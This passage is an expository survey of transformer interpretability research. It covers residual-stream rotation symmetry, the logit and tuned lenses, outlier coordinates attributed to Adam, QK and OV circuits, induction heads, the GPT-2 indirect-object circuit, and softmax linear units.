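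This works in any number of dimensions. Replace the stream x by Rx, each output matrix O by RO, and each input matrix I by IRᵀ, where Rᵀ is the transpose of R and undoes the rotation. The later layer then reads

(IRᵀ)·(Rx) = I·(RᵀR)·x = I·x

Every layer receives the same input as before, so it computes the same activations, and after the same change to U the model makes the same predictions. Without layer normalisation, any invertible matrix could replace R. Rotations also preserve lengths, so they fit better with the division by σ.

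ReLU removes this freedom inside an MLP layer. Its result depends on the axes it acts along, as with the two neurons whose totals were (3, −1), and adjusting the matrices on either side generally can't compensate for that.

In the rotation example, the first coordinate of the stream was 5 in one version of the model and −1 in the other, yet the two versions behaved identically. There is therefore no architectural reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything. Directions can still carry meaning, because the direction a neuron reads rotates with the stream. Bolukbasi and colleagues had examined single coordinates of the stream in BERT, and random directions had looked just as interpretable.

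### More neurons than dimensions

Although the residual stream has no special coordinates, layers can keep different pieces of information apart by writing them to different subspaces. An attention head typically writes to only 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can easily use subspaces that don't overlap. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream until another layer removes it. Elhage and colleagues also found that the embedding and unembedding matrices of large models mostly use a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves the rest for the layers.

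Even so, space in the residual stream looked scarce. In a 50-layer transformer where each layer has an attention block and an MLP with 4d neurons, about 100d neurons come before the midpoint and about 100d come after it. The earlier neurons can communicate with the later ones only through the stream's d dimensions at each position. Elhage and colleagues called this kind of activation vector, which sits between two larger ones, a bottleneck activation, and expected it to be unusually hard to interpret.

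At most d directions in a d-dimensional space can be mutually perpendicular. If 100d neurons each wrote along their own direction, most directions would have to overlap, and a later neuron that read one of them would pick up a little of many others. The virtual weights are limited in the same way. The matrix Iₘ·Oₗ is 4d × 4d but has rank at most d, so training cannot set its entries independently. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the layers must somehow communicate in superposition, the word Olah's group had used for car features stored among dog neurons.

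The neuron count only suggests this, because many neurons may write in nearly the same direction, be inactive on most inputs, or matter only to the next layer or two. The stream could have to carry far fewer than 100d separate things at once, and the architecture alone does not determine how many.

Some neurons seemed to free space in the residual stream. Their output weights pointed almost opposite to their input weights, so they removed from the stream what they had read. Some attention heads seemed to do something similar at the current position. Elhage and colleagues called this memory management, but added that such components might delete information only under certain conditions, which would make the deletion part of the computation. Partly because the stream was crowded, they studied virtual weights between components instead of interpreting the stream directly.

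### The logit lens

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2020) had already tried reading the stream directly. *interpreting GPT* took the vectors that GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, produces between its layers and decoded them as if they were the final output. This technique, which nostalgebraist named the logit lens, amounts to computing U·xₗ after normalisation. In the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, it turns a 1,600-dimensional stream vector into scores for 50,257 tokens. The scores reflect the contributions added to the sum so far and leave out the later ones.

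Early layers gave nonsense or a word of the right general kind. Later layers gave better guesses and often settled on the final answer well before the last layer. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top guess for the next token was first "oreceptor" and later the correct "oregressive". When a sentence had used "plasma" once and was set up to repeat it, the correct guess appeared only in the last few layers.

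At first nostalgebraist thought that GPT-2 discarded the input token almost immediately, because the decoded guesses jumped away from it after one layer. Commenters suggested also measuring how highly each layer ranked the input token. By that measure the jump was much smaller, and the first "plasma" in the text was very well preserved. In the post, nostalgebraist warns that the lens shows only some of what the activations contain.

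The post also explains why the lens works. A model could rotate its vector differently at each layer and still compute the same outputs, but the final decoding matrix would then give meaningless results for the intermediate vectors. Addition discourages this, because each layer receives the old vector unchanged and only adds to it. Elhage and colleagues describe a different rotation, which turns the stream and the unembedding together and so leaves the lens's readings unchanged.

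Layers that share a sum may still use different directions for the same feature. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reported that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for the models BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and suggested that the way a feature is represented may drift from layer to layer. The paper introduced the tuned lens, which fits a separate linear map for each layer so that the readings match the model's final predictions.

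### Coordinates that stand out anyway

The rotation argument concerns only what the architecture can compute, so training might still favour some coordinates. Tim Dettmers had reported that in large transformers a few coordinates of the stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other. If features pointed in random directions, each would spread over many coordinates, and no coordinate should stand out like this.

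In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found the same thing in a model with 200 million parameters and a 1,280-dimensional stream. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates reached an absolute value above 6 at some point in a test set. To avoid depending on that threshold, they also measured kurtosis, which indicates how often extreme values occur. The coordinates of a vector made from random directions should look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after they randomly rotated the streams.

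They then looked for the cause:

- Layer normalisation depends slightly on the axes, since it subtracts the mean of the coordinates and scales each one separately. They trained a model with a version that does neither, and the extreme values remained.
- Floating-point arithmetic loses precision when it adds numbers of very different sizes, which might reward keeping large values in separate coordinates. They rotated the trained model at random, and its loss barely changed from about 3.02.
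- They trained a model that rotated every vector on its way into and out of the stream, always by the same amount. It learned as well as the original. The extreme values now appeared along the axes that the layers used for computing, while the stream itself looked random.
- They gave each read and write its own rotation. The model again learned equally well, and the extreme values nearly disappeared.

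That left Adam, the training algorithm, as the most likely cause. Adam scales the update to each weight by the size of that weight's recent gradients, so rotating the axes changes what the model learns. The 2023 paper only tentatively attributed the outlier coordinates to Adam. Caples and Neuhaus tested this explanation in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* by training a 12-million-parameter model on simple stories. The model developed the outlier coordinates when trained with Adam but not with plain stochastic gradient descent, which doesn't scale updates separately for each weight. This is good evidence about the cause, though it comes from a very small model.

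The 2021 claim therefore holds for the architecture but not for every trained model. The rotated models predict just as well without special coordinates, so a transformer does not need them. These results do not show what the outlier coordinates represent, if anything.

### Directions that later layers favour

Gurnee and colleagues examined whether a transformer uses all directions in the stream alike in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They refined the logit lens, which treats a direction in a middle layer as if it reached the end unchanged, and applied their version mainly to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured how a small change in the stream at layer l alters the final stream at the same and later token positions. They averaged this effect over positions and a thousand prompts to obtain a matrix Jₗ, and decoded U·Jₗ·x after normalisation.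 Setting Jₗ to the identity matrix gives back the logit lens.

Each row of U·Jₗ is a direction associated with one vocabulary token. There are more of these directions than the stream has dimensions, but in the middle layers only about 25 were clearly active at a time, and together they explained at most 10% of the variation in the stream. Even so, the next MLP layer amplified them up to about ten times as much as random directions, while it amplified the output directions of individual neurons about as much as random ones. A small set of attention heads also copied the token directions between positions.

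To test whether this small share of the stream matters, Gurnee and colleagues split the vector for a concept, such as a sport the model was about to name, into a part built from these directions and a remainder. The first part held only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance. Swapping it for the matching part of another concept brought that concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder at the same strength.

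Some of this follows from the choice of directions. Jₗ measures influence on later output, so it favours directions that later layers amplify and that change the model's output. But the low share of variance does not follow from that choice, and it is a reason not to judge parts of the stream by their size. The findings are also compatible with the rotation argument, because the special directions would rotate with the stream. They add to the 2021 picture by showing that layers use this shared channel unevenly.

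### Replacing the single stream

Researchers have also begun to change the sum itself. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, a paper from ByteDance, replaced the stream with k parallel copies. Each layer reads a weighted mixture of the copies and writes its output back to all of them with different weights, and another set of weights mixes the copies with each other. If X is the matrix with one copy per row, the update is

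Xₗ = M·Xₗ₋₁ + p·Fₗ(q·Xₗ₋₁)

where M mixes the copies, the row q holds the reading weights and the column p the writing weights. An ordinary transformer is the case with one copy and every weight fixed at 1.

In a language model with a billion parameters, learned weights did not help when there was only a single copy of the stream, and average accuracy on a set of benchmarks went from 62.5% to 62.3%. Four copies raised it to 63.8%, but eight gave only 62.8%, although the loss on held-out text was nearly the same for four and eight. A larger model with four copies reached the same training loss 1.8 times faster than its baseline. The benefit appeared only with additional copies, which is consistent with the idea that room in the stream is scarce. But Zhu and colleagues designed the method to stop the vectors in deep layers from becoming too similar without weakening the gradients that train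 early layers, and their experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

*Ablate and Rescue* (2026) states that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not transfer directly to several streams. The algebra of virtual weights needs only a small change. One layer's output reaches a later layer through the first layer's writing weights, the mixing matrices in between and the later layer's reading weights. The product of these is a single number c, so the virtual weights become c·Iₘ·Oₗ. In an ordinary transformer, c is always 1. Many of the new models compute these weights from the input, so c differs from token to token, much as σ does.

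It is less clear what the separate copies do. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained a model with 781 million parameters and four streams, using a variant that constrains how the streams mix. They set two streams to zero at a given layer, measured how much the model's predictions changed, and then restored one of the two. On average, restoring a single stream reversed 58 to 84% of the change, depending on the pair, so the streams carry much of the same information. But they are not interchangeable. With streams 1 and 3 removed, restoring stream 3 reversed 82% of the change and restoring stream 1 only 67%, even though their contents had looked fairly similar. The model was weak, passing a knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts, and a more capable one might use its streams differently.

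## Splitting attention into where to look and what to copy, 2021 to 2022

Elhage and colleagues had multiplied matrices to obtain a direct connection between any two layers. The same step removes queries, keys and values from the equations for an attention head, leaving one matrix that determines where the head attends and another that determines what it writes when it attends.

### Two matrices per head

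The usual description of an attention layer treats its heads as parts of one operation. Each head h produces a result vector rʰ at every position, the layer stacks these vectors, and a large output matrix multiplies the stack. If one cuts that matrix into a block of columns for each head, the product becomes a sum:

[W_O¹ W_O² …] · [r¹; r²; …] = W_O¹·r¹ + W_O²·r² + …

Each head therefore works independently and adds its own vector to the residual stream.

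Consider a single head, and let xⱼ now stand for the stream at token position j. Its values are vⱼ = W_V·xⱼ, their weighted sum is rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ·vⱼ, and the head writes W_O·rᵢ at position i. Substituting each expression into the next gives

h(x)ᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_OV · xⱼ, where W_OV = W_O·W_V

Apart from a constant factor, the score that position i gives to position j is the dot product of the query W_Q·xᵢ and the key W_K·xⱼ:

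sᵢⱼ = (W_Q·xᵢ)ᵀ·(W_K·xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ · W_QK · xⱼ, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ·W_K

The scores determine the attention weights, so W_QK fixes where the head attends, and W_OV fixes what it writes.

In a typical model from the paper, the stream has 768 dimensions and each layer has 12 heads with 64 dimensions each. W_Q, W_K and W_V are then 64 × 768 matrices, and W_O is 768 × 64. The products W_QᵀW_K and W_OW_V are both 768 × 768, but their rank is at most 64, so a head can copy at most 64 dimensions of what the stream holds at another position. The products are useful only for analysis, and models never compute them because multiplying by the small factors one after the other takes much less computation.

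Keys and queries have no privileged basis, so the choice of coordinates for them is arbitrary and can change without changing any attention score. W_QK is the same whichever coordinates are used, so it is a better object to study than the keys and queries.

Apart from layer normalisation, softmax is the only nonlinear step in a model without MLP layers. Elhage and colleagues therefore proposed running the model twice on the same text. The first run records every attention weight, and the second reuses them instead of computing new ones. Because the weights Aᵢⱼ are constants in the second run, each head only multiplies by fixed matrices and adds, and the logits are a linear function of the tokens. This leaves two separate problems, explaining the linear function and explaining why the attention weights took the values they did.

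### Bigrams and skip-trigrams

A transformer with no layers computes the logits directly from the token embedding. If E is the embedding matrix, U is the unembedding matrix, and tᵢ is a vector with a one for the token at position i and zeros elsewhere, the logits are U·E·tᵢ. Such a model can at best learn bigram statistics, which describe how often one token follows another.

Adding one attention layer gives

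logitsᵢ = U·E·tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ · (U·W_OVʰ·E) · tⱼ

Elhage and colleagues called this step path expansion because each term follows one route from an input token to the output. The first term is the direct path, and each of the others passes through one head. The scores expand in the same way, to tᵢᵀ·(Eᵀ·W_QKʰ·E)·tⱼ.

The two matrices in brackets are the OV circuit and the QK circuit of head h. Each is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. An entry of the QK circuit shows how strongly a destination token, the one at the current position, attends to a source token earlier in the text. An entry of the OV circuit shows how much attending to that source raises the score of a possible next token. Together they describe three-token patterns, which the paper calls skip-trigrams, made up of a source token, a gap of any length, then the destination token and the next token.

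Researchers can find skip-trigrams by looking for large entries in the tables, without running the model on any text. One was "Israel", then later "K" followed by "nes", as in Knesset, Israel's parliament. Many others came from how the model splits text into tokens. The name "Ralph" is one token after a space, but two tokens, "R" and "alph", at the start of a paragraph. Some heads handled this by attending from "R" back to an earlier "Ralph" and raising the score of "alph".

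Elhage and colleagues did not claim that the algebra was new. Dong and colleagues had derived the same path structure earlier that year in *Attention is Not All You Need* (2021). They used it to study how stacked attention layers make the vectors at different positions more and more alike, and how residual connections and MLP layers counteract this. The contribution of Elhage's group was to use the paths to read what a trained model had learned.

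A head's two tables force certain errors. The effect of a skip-trigram is a product of two factors, one from the source and destination and the other from the source and next token:

f(source, destination, next) = f₁(source, destination) · f₂(source, next)

Suppose a head helps predict the last word of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". "In" and "at" must both attend to "keep", and attending to "keep" must raise the scores of both "mind" and "bay". If each preposition gives "keep" a weight of 0.5 and the OV circuit has an entry of 4 for each noun, the head adds 2 to the score of both nouns after either preposition. It therefore also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Other heads or the direct path may partly correct this, for example by making "bay" unlikely after "in" in general. The paper found such errors frequently but did not measure how much they worsened the model's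 predictions. They are an early example of a fault that can be predicted from the weights.

Describing a one-layer model as a set of bigrams and skip-trigrams can mislead, because the effect of a skip-trigram depends on everything else the head could attend to. Softmax makes the tokens in the text compete for attention. If a source token has a score of 2 and ten other tokens have scores of 0, the source gets 42% of the attention. With a hundred such tokens, it gets 7%. The tables contain all the scores, but researchers need the whole text to calculate the size of any effect. For the same reason, they can compare QK entries for one destination token with each other, but not with those for another destination token.

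The tables are also enormous, with about 2.5 billion entries in one OV circuit for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Elhage and colleagues thought they understood the one-layer model as one understands a very large database. They knew how it worked, but no one could keep all its contents in mind.

### Testing for copying

Most of the large entries they looked at involved copying, where the head attended to a token and raised the score of that same token. They used eigenvalues to detect this without reading the tables. A vector v is an eigenvector of a matrix M if M·v = λ·v, where the number λ is the eigenvalue. When M is an OV circuit and λ is a positive real number, attending to the combination of tokens represented by v raises the scores of that same combination. A random matrix should have about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, and many complex ones.

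In the one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads had mostly positive eigenvalues and so appeared to copy. This agreed with what the researchers saw when they inspected the tables. The test takes little compute because the products AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalues. An OV circuit is a 50,000 × 64 matrix times a 64 × 50,000 matrix, and reversing the order gives a 64 × 64 matrix.

But positive eigenvalues do not prove that a head copies every token. The matrix

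M = [−1 −4; 2 5]

The matrix with first row (−1, −4) and second row (2, 5) has eigenvalues 1 and 3. In a vocabulary of two tokens, a head with this OV circuit that attended fully to the first token would lower that token's score by 1 and raise the second token's score by 2. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, which show each token's effect on its own score, so positive eigenvalues guarantee copying only on average. "Copying" is also hard to define. In slightly larger models, some heads copied a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words instead of the words themselves.

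### Heads that use other heads

With a second attention layer, heads can read what earlier heads have written. Elhage and colleagues distinguished three ways in which this happens, depending on which of the second head's matrices reads the first head's output:

- **Q-composition.** The output affects the second head's queries, and therefore where it attends from a given position.
- **K-composition.** The output affects the keys, and therefore which positions attract the second head's attention.
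- **V-composition.** The output affects the values, and therefore what the second head copies.

Only V-composition adds new paths to the expansion of the logits. Two heads with patterns A¹ and A² together act like an additional head with the pattern A²A¹ and the matrix W_OV²·W_OV¹. The paper calls this a virtual attention head. For example, two heads that each attend to the previous token form a virtual head that copies from two tokens back. The number of virtual heads made from two real ones grows with the square of the number of layers, so they could matter a lot in large models.

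To check whether virtual heads mattered in a two-layer model, the researchers froze the attention patterns and repeatedly reran the model, limiting how many heads a path could pass through. Removing the virtual heads made little difference to the loss, which measures prediction error.

Q- and K-composition change the second layer's attention patterns because that layer computes its scores from a stream that already contains the first layer's output. Expanding the score xᵢᵀ·W_QK·xⱼ gives the token-to-token term from the one-layer model, plus terms in which a first-layer head has contributed to the query, the key or both. In the two-layer model, the important term was one where a first-layer head had contributed to the key.

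### An induction head, step by step

That first-layer head mostly attended to the previous token, and the second-layer heads that used its output were the induction heads. Suppose the model splits the name "Dursley" into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley" at positions 5, 6 and 7, and another "D" appears at position 40. The two heads then predict the next token as follows.

1. In the first layer, the previous-token head at position 6 attends to position 5. It writes information about "D" into the stream at position 6, alongside the information about "urs" that is already there. It does the same throughout the text, so every position now holds some information about the token before it.
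2. In the second layer, the induction head at position 40 computes its query from the current token, "D".
3. The head computes its keys from what the previous-token head wrote. The key at position 6 therefore stands for "D", although the token there is "urs".
4. The query and this key match, so position 6 gets a high score and most of the attention.
5. The OV circuit copies the token at position 6 and raises the score of "urs".

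At position 41 the same steps lead from "urs" to "ley". In symbols, the score in step 4 is

s = (E·t₄₀)ᵀ · W_QK · (W_OVᵖʳᵉᵛ · E·t₅)

where W_OVᵖʳᵉᵛ belongs to the previous-token head.

A one-layer model also copies, but it can only promote an earlier token in places where that token is generally plausible. An induction head uses what followed the current token earlier in the text, so it doesn't need to have learned that "urs" tends to follow "D". Elhage and colleagues tested this on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads attended to the right places even though normal language statistics are no help with random tokens.

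A second test used the weights. If the explanation is right, the OV circuits should copy, and the matrix formed from W_QK and the previous-token head should match each token with itself, so both should have mostly positive eigenvalues. All the induction heads met both conditions to an extreme degree. The researchers had first noticed these heads because of their strong K-composition, but that did not guarantee the result, since strong composition could just as well have produced negative eigenvalues.

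The picture of the whole model needed a correction. To find out which heads composed, the researchers had calculated

‖W_QK·W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖·‖W_OV‖)

for K-composition, with similar formulas for the other two kinds, and subtracted the value expected for random matrices. Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The published diagram showed only K-composition, all of it with the single previous-token head. Chris Olah later reported that their software had wrongly applied to this norm a shortcut that works for eigenvalues, where one may reverse the order of a product. As a result, the software had calculated something that responds strongly to induction heads and hides other kinds of composition.

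The corrected diagram still shows the link to the previous-token head. It also shows other composition, mainly two of the induction heads using a head that attends to the last several tokens. The account of how an induction head works still held, but the model was more complex than the paper had claimed.

Other researchers have since found induction heads in quite different settings. In *Attention with Markov*, Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before. Models with two or more layers consistently developed induction heads, but single-layer models did not. This fits the claim that the mechanism needs composition.

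### Induction heads in larger models

Language models predict tokens late in a text better than early ones, because they have more of the text to go on. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) calls this in-context learning and examines how much of it induction heads explain. The study covers 34 models, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters.

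In models with MLP layers, the researchers could not trace the circuit through the weights as before, so they defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the token that came after the previous occurrence of the current token, and raise that token's score. The two-layer theory had suggested what to look for, but the definition allowed heads to produce this behaviour by a different mechanism. The researchers had already seen evidence of one in GPT-2, whose residual stream contains information about position. In this mechanism, an earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position. The induction head then uses Q-composition to attend to the position after it.

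Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. Early in training, the difference was below 0.15 nats, the unit of the loss. It rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens and then hardly changed. Induction heads formed as the difference rose. One-layer models showed neither the rise nor the formation of induction heads.

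They also looked at which predictions changed. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing later mentions of "Dursley" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had twice preceded "Dursley". We would expect both changes if induction heads caused the change in the loss.

Two experiments tested the connection more directly. The first gave each head a learned number α between 0 and 1 and mixed neighbouring keys:

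kⱼ → α·kⱼ + (1 − α)·kⱼ₋₁

This change replaces the previous-token head, so an induction head needs only one layer. One-layer models with the change developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than they did without the change. In the second experiment, researchers removed heads from trained models one at a time. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads.

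The paper rated its evidence separately for two claims and three groups of models:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They account for some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

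The rating for the claim about most in-context learning in large models seems generous. The researchers had no ablations for those models and only about 15 snapshots of each during training, so the coincidence in timing is less striking than in small models. They also suggested a plausible alternative, that models may first learn to combine heads at this point, and other kinds of composition that form at the same time may account for much of the in-context learning.

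As evidence for the broader claim, they found heads in the 13-billion-parameter model that met the strict definition of an induction head and also did more abstract things. One attended to the corresponding words of a sentence in another language. Another worked on lines such as "June grape: 1", where the digit depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. At each colon, about 65% of this head's attention went to earlier lines of the right category. These examples show that induction heads can do more than literal copying, but not how often they do.

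*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) ran some of the missing ablations on more recent models, removing all induction heads from models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. On artificial token sequences, the two smaller models fell to chance, while the largest model's performance dropped sharply but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. These results are causal evidence for the role of induction heads in models with MLP layers, though artificial sequences that a model must learn from context are probably the most favourable case for these heads. The largest model's above-chance performance also suggests that other components contribute.

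### Indirect objects in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tried to explain one complete behaviour in GPT-2 small, a model that nobody had simplified for the purpose. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object and the name that appears only once.

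They measured success by subtracting the logit of the other name from the logit of the correct one. Across 100,000 sentences, the average difference was 3.56, and the model gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. This measure is lenient because it ignores all other words. The task is still in use, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reported an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model.

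The researchers worked backwards from the output using a method they called path patching. They ran the model on a sentence and replaced one head's output with the output it produced when the sentence contained three unrelated names instead. They made this replacement only along chosen paths, such as the direct path to the logits or the path to another head's queries. If the logit difference fell, that path mattered.

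The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, and its main steps use all three kinds of composition:

- **Name movers** attend from the last position to a name and copy it. The researchers confirmed the copying by multiplying the stream at names by each head's OV matrix and unembedding the result. The name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.
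- **S-inhibition heads** make the name movers avoid the repeated name, "John". They change the name movers' queries, which is Q-composition.
- **Duplicate-token heads and induction heads** detect the repetition. The S-inhibition heads copy their output, which is V-composition. The most important thing they pass on is the position of the first "John".
- **Previous-token heads** supply the keys for the induction heads through K-composition.

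In this task, other heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to a position. This is not the induction heads' usual role, so their label alone would have been misleading. The remaining classes, also unexpected, are negative name movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to, and backup name movers, which take over if the regular name movers fail. When the researchers removed all three regular name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They suspected that dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, had produced the backups.

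Wang and colleagues judged their circuit by three criteria. All of them involved replacing heads with their average output over sentences with unrelated names.

Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit's performance matches the whole model's. With all other heads replaced by their averages across sentences, the logit difference was within 0.46 of the original 3.56, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's performance. These averages preserve what the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next. The 87% therefore reflects how well the circuit chooses between the names, but does not explain how the model predicts that a name comes next.

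A complete circuit contains everything the model can use for the task, so the circuit and the full model should still behave alike after the same heads are removed from both. This held when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst sets, they found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference, so the circuit is clearly incomplete.

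Minimality means that every part is needed. For each part, removing it changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value in at least one situation, which is a low bar.

The criteria were useful because faithfulness alone can be misleading. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model, so it looked more faithful than the larger circuit, but it failed the easier completeness tests. Both circuits did about equally badly on the test that searched for the worst sets.

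The researchers also used their knowledge of the circuit to fool the model. The circuit depends on detecting which name occurs twice, so they added a sentence that repeated the other name. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time instead of 0.7%. Repeating "John", the name that already occurred twice, had no such effect. They conceded that someone could have thought of this without knowing the circuit.

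Researchers found this circuit mostly by intervening on activations. In a later layer of a full model, the residual stream contains much more than token embeddings, so researchers can't read W_QK simply as a table of tokens. Some later work therefore looks for the properties a head compares. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), for example, splits the space of a head's keys and queries into a few interpretable parts.

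### Where the expansion stops

Wang and colleagues left every MLP layer in place, so the 87% partly reflects components they had not explained. Removing any one MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of them made the model fail at the task.

Path expansion requires splitting a sum, which a nonlinear function prevents. Suppose one path adds 3 to a neuron's input and another subtracts 2. Applying ReLU to the sum gives an activation of 1, but applying it to each path separately gives 3 and 0, for a total of 3. Each path's contribution depends on the others, so no fixed matrix can describe it. Most language models use GeLU, a smoother alternative to ReLU that has the same problem.

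The algebra still works on either side of the nonlinearity. In a one-layer model with frozen attention, a neuron's input before GeLU is

w·E·tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ · (w·W_OVʰ·E) · tⱼ

where w is the neuron's row of input weights. This shows which tokens excite or inhibit the neuron, either directly or through a particular head. The neuron's output weights multiplied by U show which next tokens it promotes. The only thing missing is a description of the activation in between.

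One could also freeze the MLP layer by recording how much of its input each neuron lets through. With those values fixed, the layer would be linear for that text. But each MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, and explaining the recorded values would mean explaining what makes each neuron active at every position.

Rewriting the MLP layer as attention heads does not avoid this problem either. *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* (2023) proved that an MLP layer with ℓ neurons is equivalent to a sum of ℓ attention heads of dimension 1, given an extra token and an unusual restriction on where the heads may attend. In principle, researchers could then apply methods for attention-only models to the whole transformer. But each MLP layer of GPT-2 small would become 3,072 heads, and the nonlinearity would move into their attention patterns, which are as hard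 to explain as the neurons were.

Elhage and colleagues concluded that they would probably have to return to the approach Olah's group had used for InceptionV1, which required neurons with identifiable meanings.

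## Changing the architecture to get clearer neurons, 2022 to 2026

Researchers who train their own models can try to design them to be easier to interpret. In *Softmax Linear Units* (June 2022), Elhage and colleagues compared themselves to reverse engineers who also design the hardware. They expected that training a model with fewer polysemantic neurons, if it was possible, would be easier than disentangling an ordinary model afterwards. They began by replacing the nonlinear function in the MLP layers.

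### Making neurons compete

The usual function, GeLU, is close to x · sigmoid(1.7x). The sigmoid turns a number into a weight between 0 and 1, so each neuron's output depends only on its own total. Elhage and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with softmax, which attention heads use to divide their attention among tokens, and called the result a softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x * softmax(x)

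Here * multiplies coordinate by coordinate. A neuron with a large total now takes weight away from the others, as the paper's examples with four neurons show:

- SoLU(4, 0, 0, 0) ≈ (4, 0, 0, 0)
- SoLU(4, 1, 4, 1) ≈ (2, 0, 2, 0)
- SoLU(1, 1, 1, 1) ≈ (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼)

In the first example, the active neuron gets e⁴/(e⁴ + 3), or 95% of the weight, so its value falls only from 4 to about 3.8. In the last, each neuron gets a quarter of the weight and shrinks to a quarter of its size. Part of the difference arises because 4 is larger than 1, but (2, 0, 0, 0), which is as long as (1, 1, 1, 1), still keeps 71% of its length. A feature that has a neuron to itself therefore keeps much more of its size than one spread across several neurons, so training favors lining features up with neurons.

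Models with SoLU alone performed about as well as standard models 30 to 50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. Elhage and colleagues then added a layer normalisation directly after SoLU because they guessed that the activations were poorly scaled, and this recovered almost all of the lost performance. From 10 million to 50 billion parameters, the resulting models performed like standard models at most 5% larger or smaller. Training was less than 1% slower.

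### The rating experiment

Elhage and colleagues compared these models, with the extra normalisation, to standard ones. The models had 1, 16, 24, 40 or 64 layers, and the largest had about 50 billion parameters. The researchers drew 60 neurons at random from each model.

Three of the researchers rated the neurons without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, the rater saw about 20 passages that activated it strongly, with the active tokens shaded red. The rater had one to two minutes to decide whether a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

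In the models with up to 40 layers, the raters found such a rule for about 60% of SoLU neurons, compared with about 35% of standard ones. In the 64-layer model, the figures were 42% and 33%. With 60 neurons in each group, that gap is about five neurons and could be due to chance. Elhage and colleagues did not know why the gain shrank, but they suggested that neurons in a larger model may represent more sophisticated ideas, which a rater can't recognise in two minutes.

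They also tested a 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but the usual activation function. It scored about halfway between the other two, so competition between neurons explains only part of the gain.

SoLU helped the researchers find neurons they could understand, especially in the first MLP layer, where they had previously made almost no progress. Many early neurons put words back together from tokens or identified a token in context. For example, separate neurons responded to "die" in German, in Dutch and in Afrikaans. A middle-layer neuron responded to numbers only when they counted people. Some late neurons did the reverse of the early ones and turned words back into tokens. One fired on "st" and promoted "rag" as the next token, on the way to "stragglers".

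In the one-layer model, they could check such readings against the weights. One neuron fired on text in base64, an encoding that looks like random letters and digits. Its output weights raised the scores of mixed-case fragments and lowered those of ordinary English words.

The ratings are weaker evidence than they first seemed, because they cover only strong activations. Elhage and colleagues had hoped that a neuron with one meaning when strongly active would usually have one meaning in general. Further experiments made this look less likely, particularly when researchers deliberately optimise for clear strong activations, as they did with SoLU. Elhage and colleagues later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about the measure.

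### What the extra normalisation let back in

Layer normalisation removes differences in overall size between vectors. Without its learned scale and shift, it turns both (3, 1, 3, 1) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1) into (1, −1, 1, −1). If SoLU shrinks a whole vector because its activity is spread over many neurons, the normalisation enlarges it again.

The weights in softmax all share the denominator Σᵢ exp(xᵢ), and the normalisation cancels that too:

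LN(x * softmax(x)) = LN(x * exp(x))

The competition between neurons therefore affects the activations the raters saw, which came before the normalisation, but not what later layers receive. The remaining function grows faster than its input, so it still favours a few large activations over many small ones.

To see whether hidden features were returning this way, one researcher examined a neuron that responded to "left" and "right", especially for parts of the body. He sorted about a thousand examples from before and after the normalisation by whether they fitted this description. Unrelated examples were much more common among weak activations after the normalisation. The test was informal, and he knew whether each example came from before or after the change.

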